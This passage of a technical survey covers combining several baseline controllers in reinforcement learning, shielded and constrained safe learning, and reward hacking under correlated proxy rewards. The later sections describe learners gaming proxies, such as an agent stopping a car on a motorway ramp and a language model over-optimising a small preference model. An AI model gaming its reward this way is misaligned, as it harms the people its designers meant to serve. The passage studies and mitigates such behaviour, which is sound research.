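The simplest combination picks a baseline at random in every step, and one bad baseline can ruin it. Suppose that in each step a car has a 90% chance of following a good controller and otherwise follows one that steers off the road. Over 50 steps, the chance that the bad controller never acts is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Multiplying the probabilities that the baselines give to each action doesn't help either, because every product is zero if two deterministic controllers choose different actions.

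A designer could instead measure each baseline's average return and work only with the best. This can waste what the others know. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, one policy always goes left and another always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once can earn 3/4, and switching twice earns 1, the highest possible reward. The following rewards for three successive choices fit this description:

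| Choices | Reward |
|---|---|
| left, left, left | 1/2 |
| left, right, right | 3/4 |
| left, right, left | 1 |
| right, right, right | 1/2 |
| any other | 0 |

The values from later states show that switching would help, but the average returns don't, because they are equal. After one move to the left, going right for the rest of the run earns 3/4, while going left earns only 1/2.

### Why following the best baseline in each state works

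Let $V^k(s)$ be the value of the $k$-th baseline from state $s$. The state-wise maximum is

$$f(s) = \max_k V^k(s).$$

A *max-following* policy compares the baselines in each state and takes the action of the one with the highest value, which counts reward over the rest of the run. The antenna shield's State Predictor also chose between proposals in each state, but it compared them only on the next reward.

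Repeatedly switching controllers does no harm, even though each value assumes that one baseline stays in charge until the end. To prove this, suppose baseline $k$ is the best in state $s$, its action is $a$, and the next state is $s'$.

1. By definition, $f(s) = V^k(s)$.
2. The value of baseline $k$ is its next reward plus its value from the next state, so $V^k(s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^k(s')]$.
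3. In the next state, the best baseline is at least as good as baseline $k$, so $f(s') \ge V^k(s')$.
4. Therefore $f(s) \le r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$.

The same steps apply in $s'$ and in every state after it. For a run of $T$ steps, this gives

$$f(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + f(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1 + f(s_2)] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \dots + r_{T-1}].$$

The last expression is the value of the max-following policy, so the policy's expected return from every state is at least as high as that of every baseline. Any improvement comes from steps where the inequality is strict. In the left-right example, $f$ is 1/2 at the start, 3/4 after moving left and 1 after moving back right, so each of the first two steps gains 1/4.

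Following the best controller in each state can earn arbitrarily more than following any one of them throughout. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three positions in a row, where each move to a neighbouring position earns 1 and pushing against an end earns nothing. A controller that always moves right earns at most 2, and so does one that always moves left. A policy that follows the better of the two in each position turns round at the ends and earns 100 in 100 steps.

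Max-following can also fall far short of the optimum. If no baseline can complete a good route, the route's first step has no value under any of them, and the policy may never take it. The result can also depend on how ties are broken. At the start of the left-right example, both baselines have a value of 1/2, and a max-following policy that happens to go right continues right and earns only 1/2, the same as either baseline.

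In practice, the learner can only estimate the values. As with the State Predictor's forecasts, errors of up to $e$ can make each choice up to $2e$ worse than the best one. The inequality in step 4 can then fail by up to $2e$ at every step, so the policy may fall below $f(s_0)$ by up to $2eT$. With 500 steps and errors of up to 1 point, the shortfall could reach 1,000 points. Hussing and colleagues prove that with sufficiently small errors, the policy stays close to the best single baseline, but they also give an example in which small errors eliminate the entire gain from switching.

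### Looking one step ahead

If one baseline is best in every state, max-following simply copies it. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose *max-aggregation* as their benchmark. It considers every possible action, including those that no baseline would take, and picks the one with the highest

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[f(s')].$$

The best baseline's action is one of the candidates, so the chosen action scores at least as high and the same proof applies. With a single baseline, max-aggregation is the standard one-step improvement of that policy. The learner also doesn't need to see the baselines' actions, only the rewards they receive.

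Neither policy is always better. The rewards below follow another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, with some numbers filled in:

| Choices | Reward |
|---|---|
| left, left, left | 0.6 |
| left, right, right | 0.7 |
| left, right, left | 1 |
| right, left, left | 0.75 |
| right, right, right | 0.5 |
| any other | 0 |

At the start, always going left is worth 0.6 and always going right is worth 0.5, so max-following goes left. From there, always going right is worth 0.7 and always going left is still worth 0.6, so it switches to the right, then goes back to the left for a reward of 1. Max-aggregation compares the states its first move could lead to. The best baseline would earn 0.7 after moving left and 0.75 after moving right, so max-aggregation goes right and ends with 0.75.

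Max-aggregation undervalues the left side here because $f$ is based on following a single baseline from then on, although the policy can switch again. With other rewards, max-following leads to the worse choice. Max-aggregation is at least as good as max-following when one baseline is best in every state, but if the baselines have different strengths, which method does better depends on the task.

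### MAMBA: learning what each baseline is worth

Both policies need values that nobody knows in advance. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, estimates them while it trains a learner. In each round:

1. The learner acts until a random moment, then a randomly chosen baseline takes over and finishes the run.
2. The rewards after the handover serve as training data for a neural network that estimates this baseline's value.
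3. The learner completes a run on its own. MAMBA scores each of its actions by
$$\hat A_t = r_t + \hat f(s_{t+1}) - \hat f(s_t),$$
where $\hat f$ is the highest of the estimated values.
4. MAMBA makes actions with high scores more likely.

After the last round, the designer keeps the best policy found in any round.

The score in step 3 looks only one step ahead. MAMBA can also add the scores of later steps, weighted by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

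$$\hat A_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \hat A_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel out and leave the total remaining reward minus $\hat f(s_t)$, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A high $\lambda$ lets the learner improve further on weak baselines and rely less on accurate value estimates. But it also makes the scores vary more from run to run, so learning takes more data.

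For $N$ rounds, the expected return of the best policy found is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_0)] + \Delta - \epsilon_\Pi - O\!\left(\beta + \sqrt{\nu/N}\right).$$

Here $\Delta \ge 0$ is the gain from looking ahead. The loss $\epsilon_\Pi$ arises at $\lambda = 0$ if the learner's network cannot represent the max-aggregation policy. The last term contains the bias $\beta$ and the variance $\nu$ of the training signal. More rounds average out the variance, but the bias remains until the value estimates improve. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the loss from a limited policy class in a related setting, where the learner can query an expert's values. How much these values help depends crucially on whether the learner could represent the expert's policy.

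The main burden is estimating every baseline's value. A learner with one baseline can directly use the returns it observes after handing over control, but a learner with several doesn't know which is best from a given state, so it needs accurate estimates for all of them. In the smaller experiments, MAMBA had eight training runs per round and used half of them to estimate values, so with eight baselines, each got a new run only every second round on average.

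Running the baselines also requires access to the system or a simulator. For compiler optimisation, *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* uses a weaker standard, the best single baseline for each context, which a learner can try to match using existing records.

### Adding weaker baselines

Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated tasks, with eight random seeds for each. The baselines were partly trained neural networks with these scores:

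| Task | Numbers in the state | Baselines available | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 8 | 87 | 9 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 8 | 8 | 4,244 | 2,440 |
| Running on two legs | 17 | 4 | 1,726 | 1,395 |
| Walking on four legs | 111 | 4 | 1,051 | 776 |

Cheng and colleagues compared MAMBA with ordinary reinforcement learning and with AggreVaTeD, an earlier method that improves on the best baseline one step at a time. At $\lambda = 0.9$, MAMBA greatly outperformed both on all four tasks, even with one baseline. Much of its advantage over AggreVaTeD therefore came from looking several steps ahead. On the two running and walking tasks, the methods with baselines had an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning because they started from a copy of the best baseline. Cheng and colleagues attribute ordinary reinforcement learning's poor result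 on the four-legged task to their limit on the number of runs per round, which applied however short the runs were.

Cheng and colleagues added the baselines from highest average return to lowest, and the learner still tended to do better with more of them. A baseline with a low average may be the best one in some states, and adding it can't lower the state-wise maximum. The benefit was smaller in the tasks with more complex states. In the two balancing tasks, they also tried stronger sets of baselines, and beyond a certain number, adding more made the results worse. Each extra baseline left fewer runs for estimating the others, and there was less to gain when the set was already strong.

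In another test, Cheng and colleagues presented the baselines for the pole-balancing task in random order, as if the designer did not know which was best. MAMBA learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning when it had one randomly chosen baseline, but significantly faster when it had several. Including more than one controller therefore helps protect against picking a very bad one, although Cheng and colleagues note that a baseline must behave with some purpose to be useful. One that acts completely at random gives the learner little to improve on.

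### MAPS: spending runs on promising baselines

MAMBA chooses baselines at random, so it spends as many runs on one that is clearly poor as on the best. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, replaced the random choice with the optimistic rule familiar from bandits. At the handover, their algorithm MAPS picks the baseline with the highest

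$$\hat V^k(s) + \sqrt{\frac{2T^2\log(2/\delta)}{N_k(s)}},$$

where $N_k(s)$ is the number of runs in which baseline $k$ has started from state $s$, and $\delta$ is a small accepted probability of error. The second term is a bonus for baselines with few runs. If the state varies continuously and never repeats exactly, MAPS trains several value networks for each baseline and uses their disagreement as the bonus.

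An extended version, MAPS-SE, also chooses when the learner hands control to a baseline. The learner continues until it reaches a state where the value of the most promising baseline is still uncertain, so the algorithm doesn't use runs on states where that value is already well estimated.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which baseline $i$ trails the best one in some state. Ignoring common factors, Liu and colleagues show that MAPS needs about $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$ runs from that state to find the best baseline. Their bound for choosing among the $K$ baselines at random is $K$ times as high. Comparing the two bounds overstates the difference, because random choice gives all baselines roughly the same number of runs, and about $K/\Delta_{\min}^2$ runs are enough to tell the best baseline from the second best, which trails it by $\Delta_{\min}$. Suppose that of ten baselines, one trails the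 best by 1 point and the other eight trail by 10. MAPS then needs about a fifth as many runs as random choice. If all nine trail by 1 point, it needs almost as many.

MAPS outperformed MAMBA, ordinary reinforcement learning and the best baseline on three of four control tasks, each with three baselines. The exception was a walking task, where Liu and colleagues suspect that strong baselines and limited memory for past runs led to inaccurate value estimates early on. In a running task with a good, a mediocre and a bad baseline, MAPS soon concentrated on the good one, while MAMBA kept using all three about equally. This shows that MAPS can identify the best baseline, but it is weaker evidence that MAPS combines the strengths of different baselines, because a designer could also have found the best of the three by testing each one.

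### RPI: when no baseline has good advice

MAMBA and MAPS compare the learner with the baselines even in states where it has already overtaken all of them. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, solve this by adding the learner to the set:

$$f^+(s) = \max\{V^1(s), \dots, V^K(s),\ V^{\pi}(s)\},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Where a baseline is still better, their algorithm, RPI, learns from it. In other states it compares the learner with its own past performance, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The comparison point therefore rises as the learner improves.

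At a handover, RPI compares an optimistic estimate of each baseline's value with a pessimistic estimate of the learner's. Suppose the learner's estimated value is 60 with an uncertainty of 10, and a baseline's is 45 with an uncertainty of 8. RPI compares 50 for the learner with 53 for the baseline, so the baseline takes over. The learner keeps control only when it is fairly certain to be better. When scoring actions, RPI is instead cautious about the baselines, and uses the learner's own value if the highest estimate in a state is too uncertain.

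RPI achieved the highest return on all eight tasks, four with simulated bodies or pendulums and four with a robot arm. Each task used three baselines and five trials. Ordinary reinforcement learning overtook the pure imitation methods late in training on most tasks with frequent rewards. When the only reward came for completing the task, such as closing a window, imitation learned faster but soon stopped improving. RPI began with imitation and then continued learning on its own.

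One experiment tested whether a varied set of baselines helps. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, RPI reached a return of 645 with three different baselines, but less than 600 with any one of them. Another experiment compared RPI with a version that used plain estimates, without the optimistic and pessimistic adjustments. The full version did about 40% better overall.

### Reusing old controllers without a new policy

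A designer who only wants to combine existing controllers doesn't need to train a separate learner. Hussing and colleagues' MaxIteration algorithm builds a max-following policy one step at a time. It estimates each baseline's value from the starting states and selects the best one there. It then runs this selection for one step, estimates the values in the states it reaches, and repeats the process to the end. The estimates have to be accurate only in states that the combined policy visits.

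With four baselines and runs of 500 steps, this would take 2,000 estimates, so the version used in the experiments chooses again only after several steps. The theory also requires very accurate estimates for long tasks. When the length of a run doubles, the permitted squared error falls to a sixteenth of its previous value.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm with controllers trained for related tasks. For instance, the task might be to push a box, given one controller that puts a box into a bin and another that pushes a plate. In every case, the combined policy's return was at least as high as the better controller's. Sometimes it completed a task that neither controller could complete alone, but in other cases its return rose and it still failed the task. Training the better controller further on the same amount of new data produced smaller improvements. Hussing and colleagues expect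 that with much longer training, this controller would eventually overtake the combined policy, which can use only actions that one of the controllers proposes. They could not get a useful result from MAPS on these tasks, even after reasonable tuning.

### Work since 2025

*Multi-CALF* (2025) switches between a policy that performs well and one that is proven to eventually reach the goal. At each step, it compares how much the estimated value has improved under each policy, relative to an earlier reference value. The combined policy keeps the guarantee, and it outperformed both policies on a simulated hopping robot. Unlike MAMBA, which treats all baselines alike, Multi-CALF uses one policy for performance and the other for reliability.

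In *Lever* (2026), the designer assembles a policy for a new combination of objectives from a library of existing ones, without retraining. This works well if the library already covers the necessary transitions between states. Keeping more than a few candidates for each part of the task adds computation but hardly improves the result, much as adding baselines eventually stopped helping MAMBA.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) deals with recordings from several people of unknown skill. It models each person's behaviour as a mixture of an optimal and a suboptimal behaviour that are the same for everyone, in proportions set by the person's skill level between 0 and 1. This suits people who do the same task with varying skill, but it seems less suitable for two controllers that are each good in a different part of the state space. According to *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation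 under Uncertainty* (2026), most studies in that field, which includes routing and scheduling problems, still learn from a single expert.

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train one model, the student, to imitate several stronger ones, the teachers. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that existing systems assign each question to a teacher by subject, without checking that the teacher is reliable on it. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) weights the teachers separately for each word or part of a word. On two sets of training data, this method closed 91.5% and 98.0% of the gap between the untrained student and teachers assigned with perfect knowledge of each question's subject. The best alternative that also worked without subject labels closed about 54% on both.

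*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) evaluates a teacher's action by what happens if the student takes it and then finishes the answer alone. MAMBA instead computes values as if the best baseline finishes the run. The difference matters when a teacher's first step is good only if followed by further steps that the student cannot yet manage.

### Performance while the learner is training

The guarantees for MAMBA, MAPS and RPI apply only to the best policy from all the rounds, so during training any number of earlier policies can be worse than every baseline. The published learning curves show the best return so far, which cannot fall even if the current policy gets worse. Finding the best policy also takes additional runs, and in the pole-balancing experiments Cheng and colleagues used eight per round just to evaluate the learner.

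MAMBA hands over to a baseline to collect data, not to keep the system safe. The learner acts first, and in half of the training runs it acts until the end. When a baseline does take over, it may have to continue from a state that it would never have entered itself, and it may not be able to recover from there even if it normally performs well.

MaxIteration carries less risk, because every action during training comes from an existing controller. But it has to try the weak controllers as well as the strong ones, and it puts them in unfamiliar states. For a live system, a designer could build a max-following policy in a simulator, measure its performance, and then use it as the baseline for a method such as StepMix, which limits the expected loss while the learner explores.

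## When doing as well as the baseline is not safe

A learner that never does worse than its baseline can still be unsafe. If the baseline runs red lights, a learner that runs them just as often passes the test. The test also fails when the return leaves out something important, because a learner can then raise its return while making the real outcome worse.

### Learning from a baseline that breaks the limits

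Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, start from a baseline that is useful but may violate the constraints. They compare it to driving an unfamiliar vehicle, where old habits help but need adjusting. The learner has to keep its expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ within a limit $h_C$. Their algorithm, SPACE, makes each update in three steps:

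1. It changes the policy slightly to increase the return.
2. If the result differs from the baseline by more than a distance $h_D$, it moves to the nearest policy within that distance.
3. If the result exceeds the cost limit, it moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

The update applies the cost limit last, so the limit overrides the pull towards the baseline. Take a van whose policy is a single number, its speed. The limit is 100 km/h, the baseline drives at 120, the learner drives at 80, and $h_D$ is 10. Step 1 raises the learner's speed to 85, step 2 moves it to 110, and step 3 brings it back to 100. (Real updates are much smaller.) The baseline breaks the limit, but it still helps the learner find a faster legal speed. But if the best speed is 90, because faster driving wastes fuel, the learner can't stay there, since every update pulls it up to 110 and then back to 100.

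SPACE therefore increases the distance whenever the cost has risen or the return has fallen since the previous update:

$$h_D \leftarrow h_D + v\,\big(J_C(\pi) - h_C\big)^2,$$

where $v$ is a positive constant. The van needs a distance of 30 before it can settle at 90. The formula doesn't ensure this, since the increase is zero when the policy's cost is exactly at the limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted region may never grow enough to include the best policy.

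They tested SPACE on five simulated tasks:

| Task | Reward | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | collecting green apples | collect only a few red ones |
| Circling | moving in a wide circle | stay inside a smaller area |
| Traffic lights | high throughput | no light stays red for more than 7 seconds |
| Merging traffic | high throughput | human-driven cars are slow for at most 10 seconds |
| Car racing | covering the track | brake at most 5 times |

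The competing methods either ignored the baseline or reduced the reward when the policy departed from it. On average, SPACE earned 40% more reward than these methods, with a tenth as many constraint violations. On the traffic and racing tasks, it was the only method that met the constraint every time. A competitor ended with more reward on the traffic-light task, but only because the competitors never found a policy that met the constraint. The racing baseline imitated a human player and was too poor to solve the task. SPACE's policy first moved closer to this baseline and later moved away.

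On the gathering and circling tasks, Yang and colleagues also tested SPACE with two deliberately flawed baselines, one with almost no cost and one that exceeded the limit but earned more reward. SPACE met the limit with both. It learned faster at first with the baseline that exceeded the limit, and faster later with the low-cost one, which left it room to explore. SPACE learned less when its allowed distance from the baseline was fixed. On the circling task, the version with an adjustable distance earned 2.3 times as much reward as the fixed version.

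SPACE reduced violations tenfold but did not eliminate them. It came within the limit at least twice as fast as its competitors, but it needed some updates to get there, and on a real road those updates would put other drivers at risk. The limit also applies to an average over runs, and SPACE doesn't require the learner's return to be at least as high as the baseline's. An operator who wants a minimum return has to add it as another constraint.

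### Shields built from a specification

If no violation is acceptable, the designer can list the forbidden situations and compute a shield from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner's task is to save energy, but nobody knows how energy use depends on the water level.

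The designer writes the rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "in the next second", two of them are

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big).$$

The second rule means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. The shield has to plan ahead, because opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres. With one decision per second, the flow limits lead to these rules for a valve that is free to change:

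| Valve now | Action | Allowed when the level is |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | open it | below 94 litres |
| Closed | keep it closed | above 1 litre |
| Open | close it | above 3 litres |
| Open | keep it open | below 98 litres |

At least one action is allowed at every level, so the tank never overflows or runs dry, whichever allowed action the learner picks. For larger problems, an algorithm starts with a list of the forbidden states. It then adds every state from which the environment can move the system into a listed state whatever the controller does, and repeats this until the list stops growing.

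The shield requires the capacity and the range of possible flows, but not the flows' probabilities, the energy use, or a baseline. The antenna shield, by contrast, had no list of forbidden states and relied on having at least one safe baseline.

An absolute guarantee of safety is often impossible. Any gust of wind might push a drone into a building, so a shield that allows no risk may forbid every useful route. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes probabilistic shields, which allow an action if the system can still keep the risk of reaching a forbidden state within the next $h$ steps to at most $\varepsilon$. In one simulation, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a delivery drone in each cell, and $h$ was 20. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take the long way around the buildings. With $\varepsilon$ at 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and collected more reward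 than it did with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

These shields check each action on the assumption that the learner will be careful afterwards. Suppose a risky action has an 8% chance of causing a crash and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action at the first step because the learner could avoid it from then on, and it allows the action again at each later step for the same reason. A learner that takes the risk all four times has a 28% chance of crashing. A shield that counts the risks already taken would prevent this, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be conservative.

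### Shielding the baseline as well

Computing a shield normally takes a model of the system, which an operator with only a log may not have. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds the shield from the log and combines it with SPIBB. This addresses a weakness of SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, including any dangerous actions. The designer has to specify the unsafe states, the states to reach and which transitions are possible. The method then

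1. estimates the probability of each transition, with an interval around each estimate,
2. finds, for each action, the lowest probability within those intervals of reaching a target before an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards,
3. forbids the action if that probability is too low,
4. and removes the forbidden actions from the baseline before SPIBB improves it.

Suppose a baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the shield forbids the second action, it splits that action's probability equally between the other two, raising them to 0.65 and 0.35.

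The margin on either side of each estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in the log and $\delta_T$ is the accepted probability of error for one transition. One of the tests uses a frozen lake with 64 cells and four moves. If each move has three possible outcomes, there are 768 transitions. With a total error probability of 10%, an action that appears 100 times has a margin of 0.22. An action that appears three times has a margin of 1.27, so its interval covers every possible probability. With a small log, the shield therefore depends mostly on the map of possible transitions and avoids moves that might lead to a hole. This fits the results, in which small logs produced policies that kept out of the holes but never reached the goal.

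The experiments covered four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones when logs were small, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but results were similar when logs were large. The difference was greatest in a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every log size.

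An operator with a good controller should expect less improvement from a shield. In three of the four tasks, the baseline acted at random half the time, so a shield had many dangerous actions to remove. The accepted probability of failure from each state was also 20% in three of the tasks. The main measure of safety was whether the average return was above zero, but a policy that usually reaches the goal can have a positive average return even if it sometimes falls into a hole.

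The performance guarantee also changes, because the method compares the new policy with the *shielded* baseline. If the original controller earned much of its return from risky actions, the new policy may be safer but earn less. More data can also lower the shielded baseline's performance, as it did in some tasks, because narrower intervals bring actions that were previously too uncertain within the fixed limit.

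### Passing the test on the wrong score

All these methods require someone to identify the harm in advance. In a simulation of a motorway on-ramp, the designer wanted short journeys and rewarded the learner for a high average speed. The learner, which controlled a few automated cars among human drivers, stopped one of its cars on the ramp. The cars behind it could not merge, so the motorway traffic flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the drivers on the ramp never arrived.

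Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a baseline to define this kind of failure. Let $R$ be the true reward, which the designer cares about but can't give to the learner, and $\tilde R$ the *proxy* that the learner receives. A reasonable proxy has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(b,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

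Here $J(b,R)$ is the baseline's average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and the $\sigma$ are standard deviations under the baseline. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy $\pi$ that a learner has optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(b,R).$$

The correlation condition excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It is much weaker than requiring that no learner could exploit the proxy, which earlier work found only rescaled copies of the true reward can satisfy. It also describes how designers choose a proxy: they observe ordinary behaviour and pick something that correlates with good results in that behaviour. For example, human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so under human driving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys.

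Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway on-ramp | rewards average speed, not short journeys | imitation of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic restrictions | omits the political cost of some decisions | imitation of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Insulin dosing | gives priority to saving money on insulin | imitation of a standard feedback controller |
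| Language model training | uses a small, less reliable model of human preferences | the language model before this training |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | rewards standing where all the plants look watered | a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the baseline, but optimising the proxy led to a lower true reward than the baseline's. On the motorway, the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, even though the new policy would have passed a test on average speed.

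### Limiting the departure from the baseline

If the proxy is reliable where the baseline goes, the learner can stay mostly within that territory. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much this differs from the baseline's share:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)}.$$

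Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(b,R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right].$$

The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance $1-r^2$ under the baseline. The square root limits how much of the policy's higher score can come from the remainder. If the proxy rises by more than this limit, the true reward must have risen too.

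For example, take a simplified motorway with three situations:

| | Slow traffic | Fast traffic | Ramp blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| True score | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Baseline's share of time | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| A learner that always blocks the ramp | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A learner that speeds up traffic | 29% | 70% | 1% |

The correlation under the baseline is 0.73. Blocking the ramp raises the proxy score by 29.7 and lowers the true score by 49.5. Its divergence is 99, so the bound is far below zero and doesn't guarantee improvement. Speeding up traffic raises the proxy score by only 4.1, but its divergence is 0.17, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.7, compared with an actual gain of 4.1.

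The learner can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In practice the divergence has to be estimated, and Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network for this, which learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the baseline's. They compared this penalty with the more common one on differences in *action* probabilities, and tried two measures of divergence for each. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best setting of each kind:

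| Environment | Baseline | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on time spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

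A penalty on actions can miss small changes that accumulate. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the baseline in each decision, but the patient's blood sugar may end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general. SPACE also measures distance by action probabilities, so staying close to the baseline by that measure would not rule out reward hacking. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

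The table makes the method look somewhat better than it should, because the experimenters chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. The results depend heavily on this choice. On the motorway, the best setting of the $\chi^2$ penalty on time spent gave −1,150, while a quarter of that strength gave −54,350. For insulin, five times the best strength gave −113,300, which is worse than the baseline. The formula for the right strength depends on $r$, so someone has to measure the true reward on at least a sample of the baseline's behaviour.

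Staying close to the baseline also limits what the learner can gain. Training with the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the motorway and insulin-dosing tasks, but only 21% in the pandemic task. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which a better policy exists among the states and actions the baseline already visits, but a designer can never use the bound to confirm an improvement, and so would have to keep the baseline if they required proof.

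Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the earlier guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the learner against the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. With rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the baseline, their bound on the true gain is

$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}.$$

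In the motorway example, this raises the guaranteed gain for speeding up traffic from 1.7 to 2.3. It also gives the exact loss for the learner that blocks the ramp, 49.5, whereas the earlier bound was about 60. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments.

Neither bound applies to situations that the baseline never enters. If no human driver had ever blocked the ramp, the correlation would contain no information about blocking it, and the true reward for doing so could be arbitrarily low. Avoiding such situations removes this risk, but it also rules out any improvement that requires entering them.

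### Separate constraints and independent measures

A designer who foresees the blocked ramp can forbid it directly, for example with the merging task's rule that human-driven cars may be slow for at most 10 seconds. But Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right constraints and weights. A designer who overlooked the ramp when writing the reward may also overlook it when choosing constraints.

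Even a known harm can be hard to express as a constraint. A car heading for a wall at high speed violates nothing until it hits the wall, and a limit on expected cost gives the learner little warning. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, train a separate measure of future risk. In its simplest form, for a deterministic policy, it is

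$$F^\pi(s) = \gamma^{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a crash 50 steps away gives a risk of 0.08, a crash 10 steps away gives 0.60, and a policy that never crashes has a risk of zero. When an update that improves the return would increase the risk, their algorithm removes the conflicting part. They prove that both then improve, provided the step is small enough and the calculated directions are exact. In an emergency-braking test, the learned policy remained safe from every starting state they tried, and its results were on average within 1.05% of the optimum. A learner has to estimate those directions from data, so the proof doesn't fully cover its training. The designer also still has to supply the constraints.

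Another safeguard is to judge the finished policy by a measure not used in its training. In the language model experiment, a small preference model provided the proxy reward and a much larger one represented the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues then had a third model compare the trained model's answers with those from before training. With the usual penalty, the median run won 51.5% of these comparisons, but one of the five runs won only 11.9%, a failure that checking only the median would have missed. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, all five runs won between 52% and 54%.

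This check works only if nobody optimises for the new measure. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the larger preference model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Rejecting policies until one passes has a similar effect, but more slowly. A second measure can also miss the same problem as the first. For example, checking average speed with better sensors would still not reveal the drivers stuck on the ramp.

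### A baseline that no longer meets its criterion

A controller that was acceptable when the operator approved it may not remain acceptable. Suppose a phone network's minimum score is 55, and its existing controller scored 60 when the operator measured it. Traffic has since grown, and the controller now scores 50. A learner that scores 52 passes if the operator compares it with the controller's current score, even though it is below the minimum. If the operator compares it with the old score of 60 instead, the learner fails, and the network falls back on the controller, which now scores even lower than the learner.

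Conditions can also improve. If the old controller would now score 70, a learner that scores 62 still beats the recorded figure, but switching to it lowers the network's score by 8 points.

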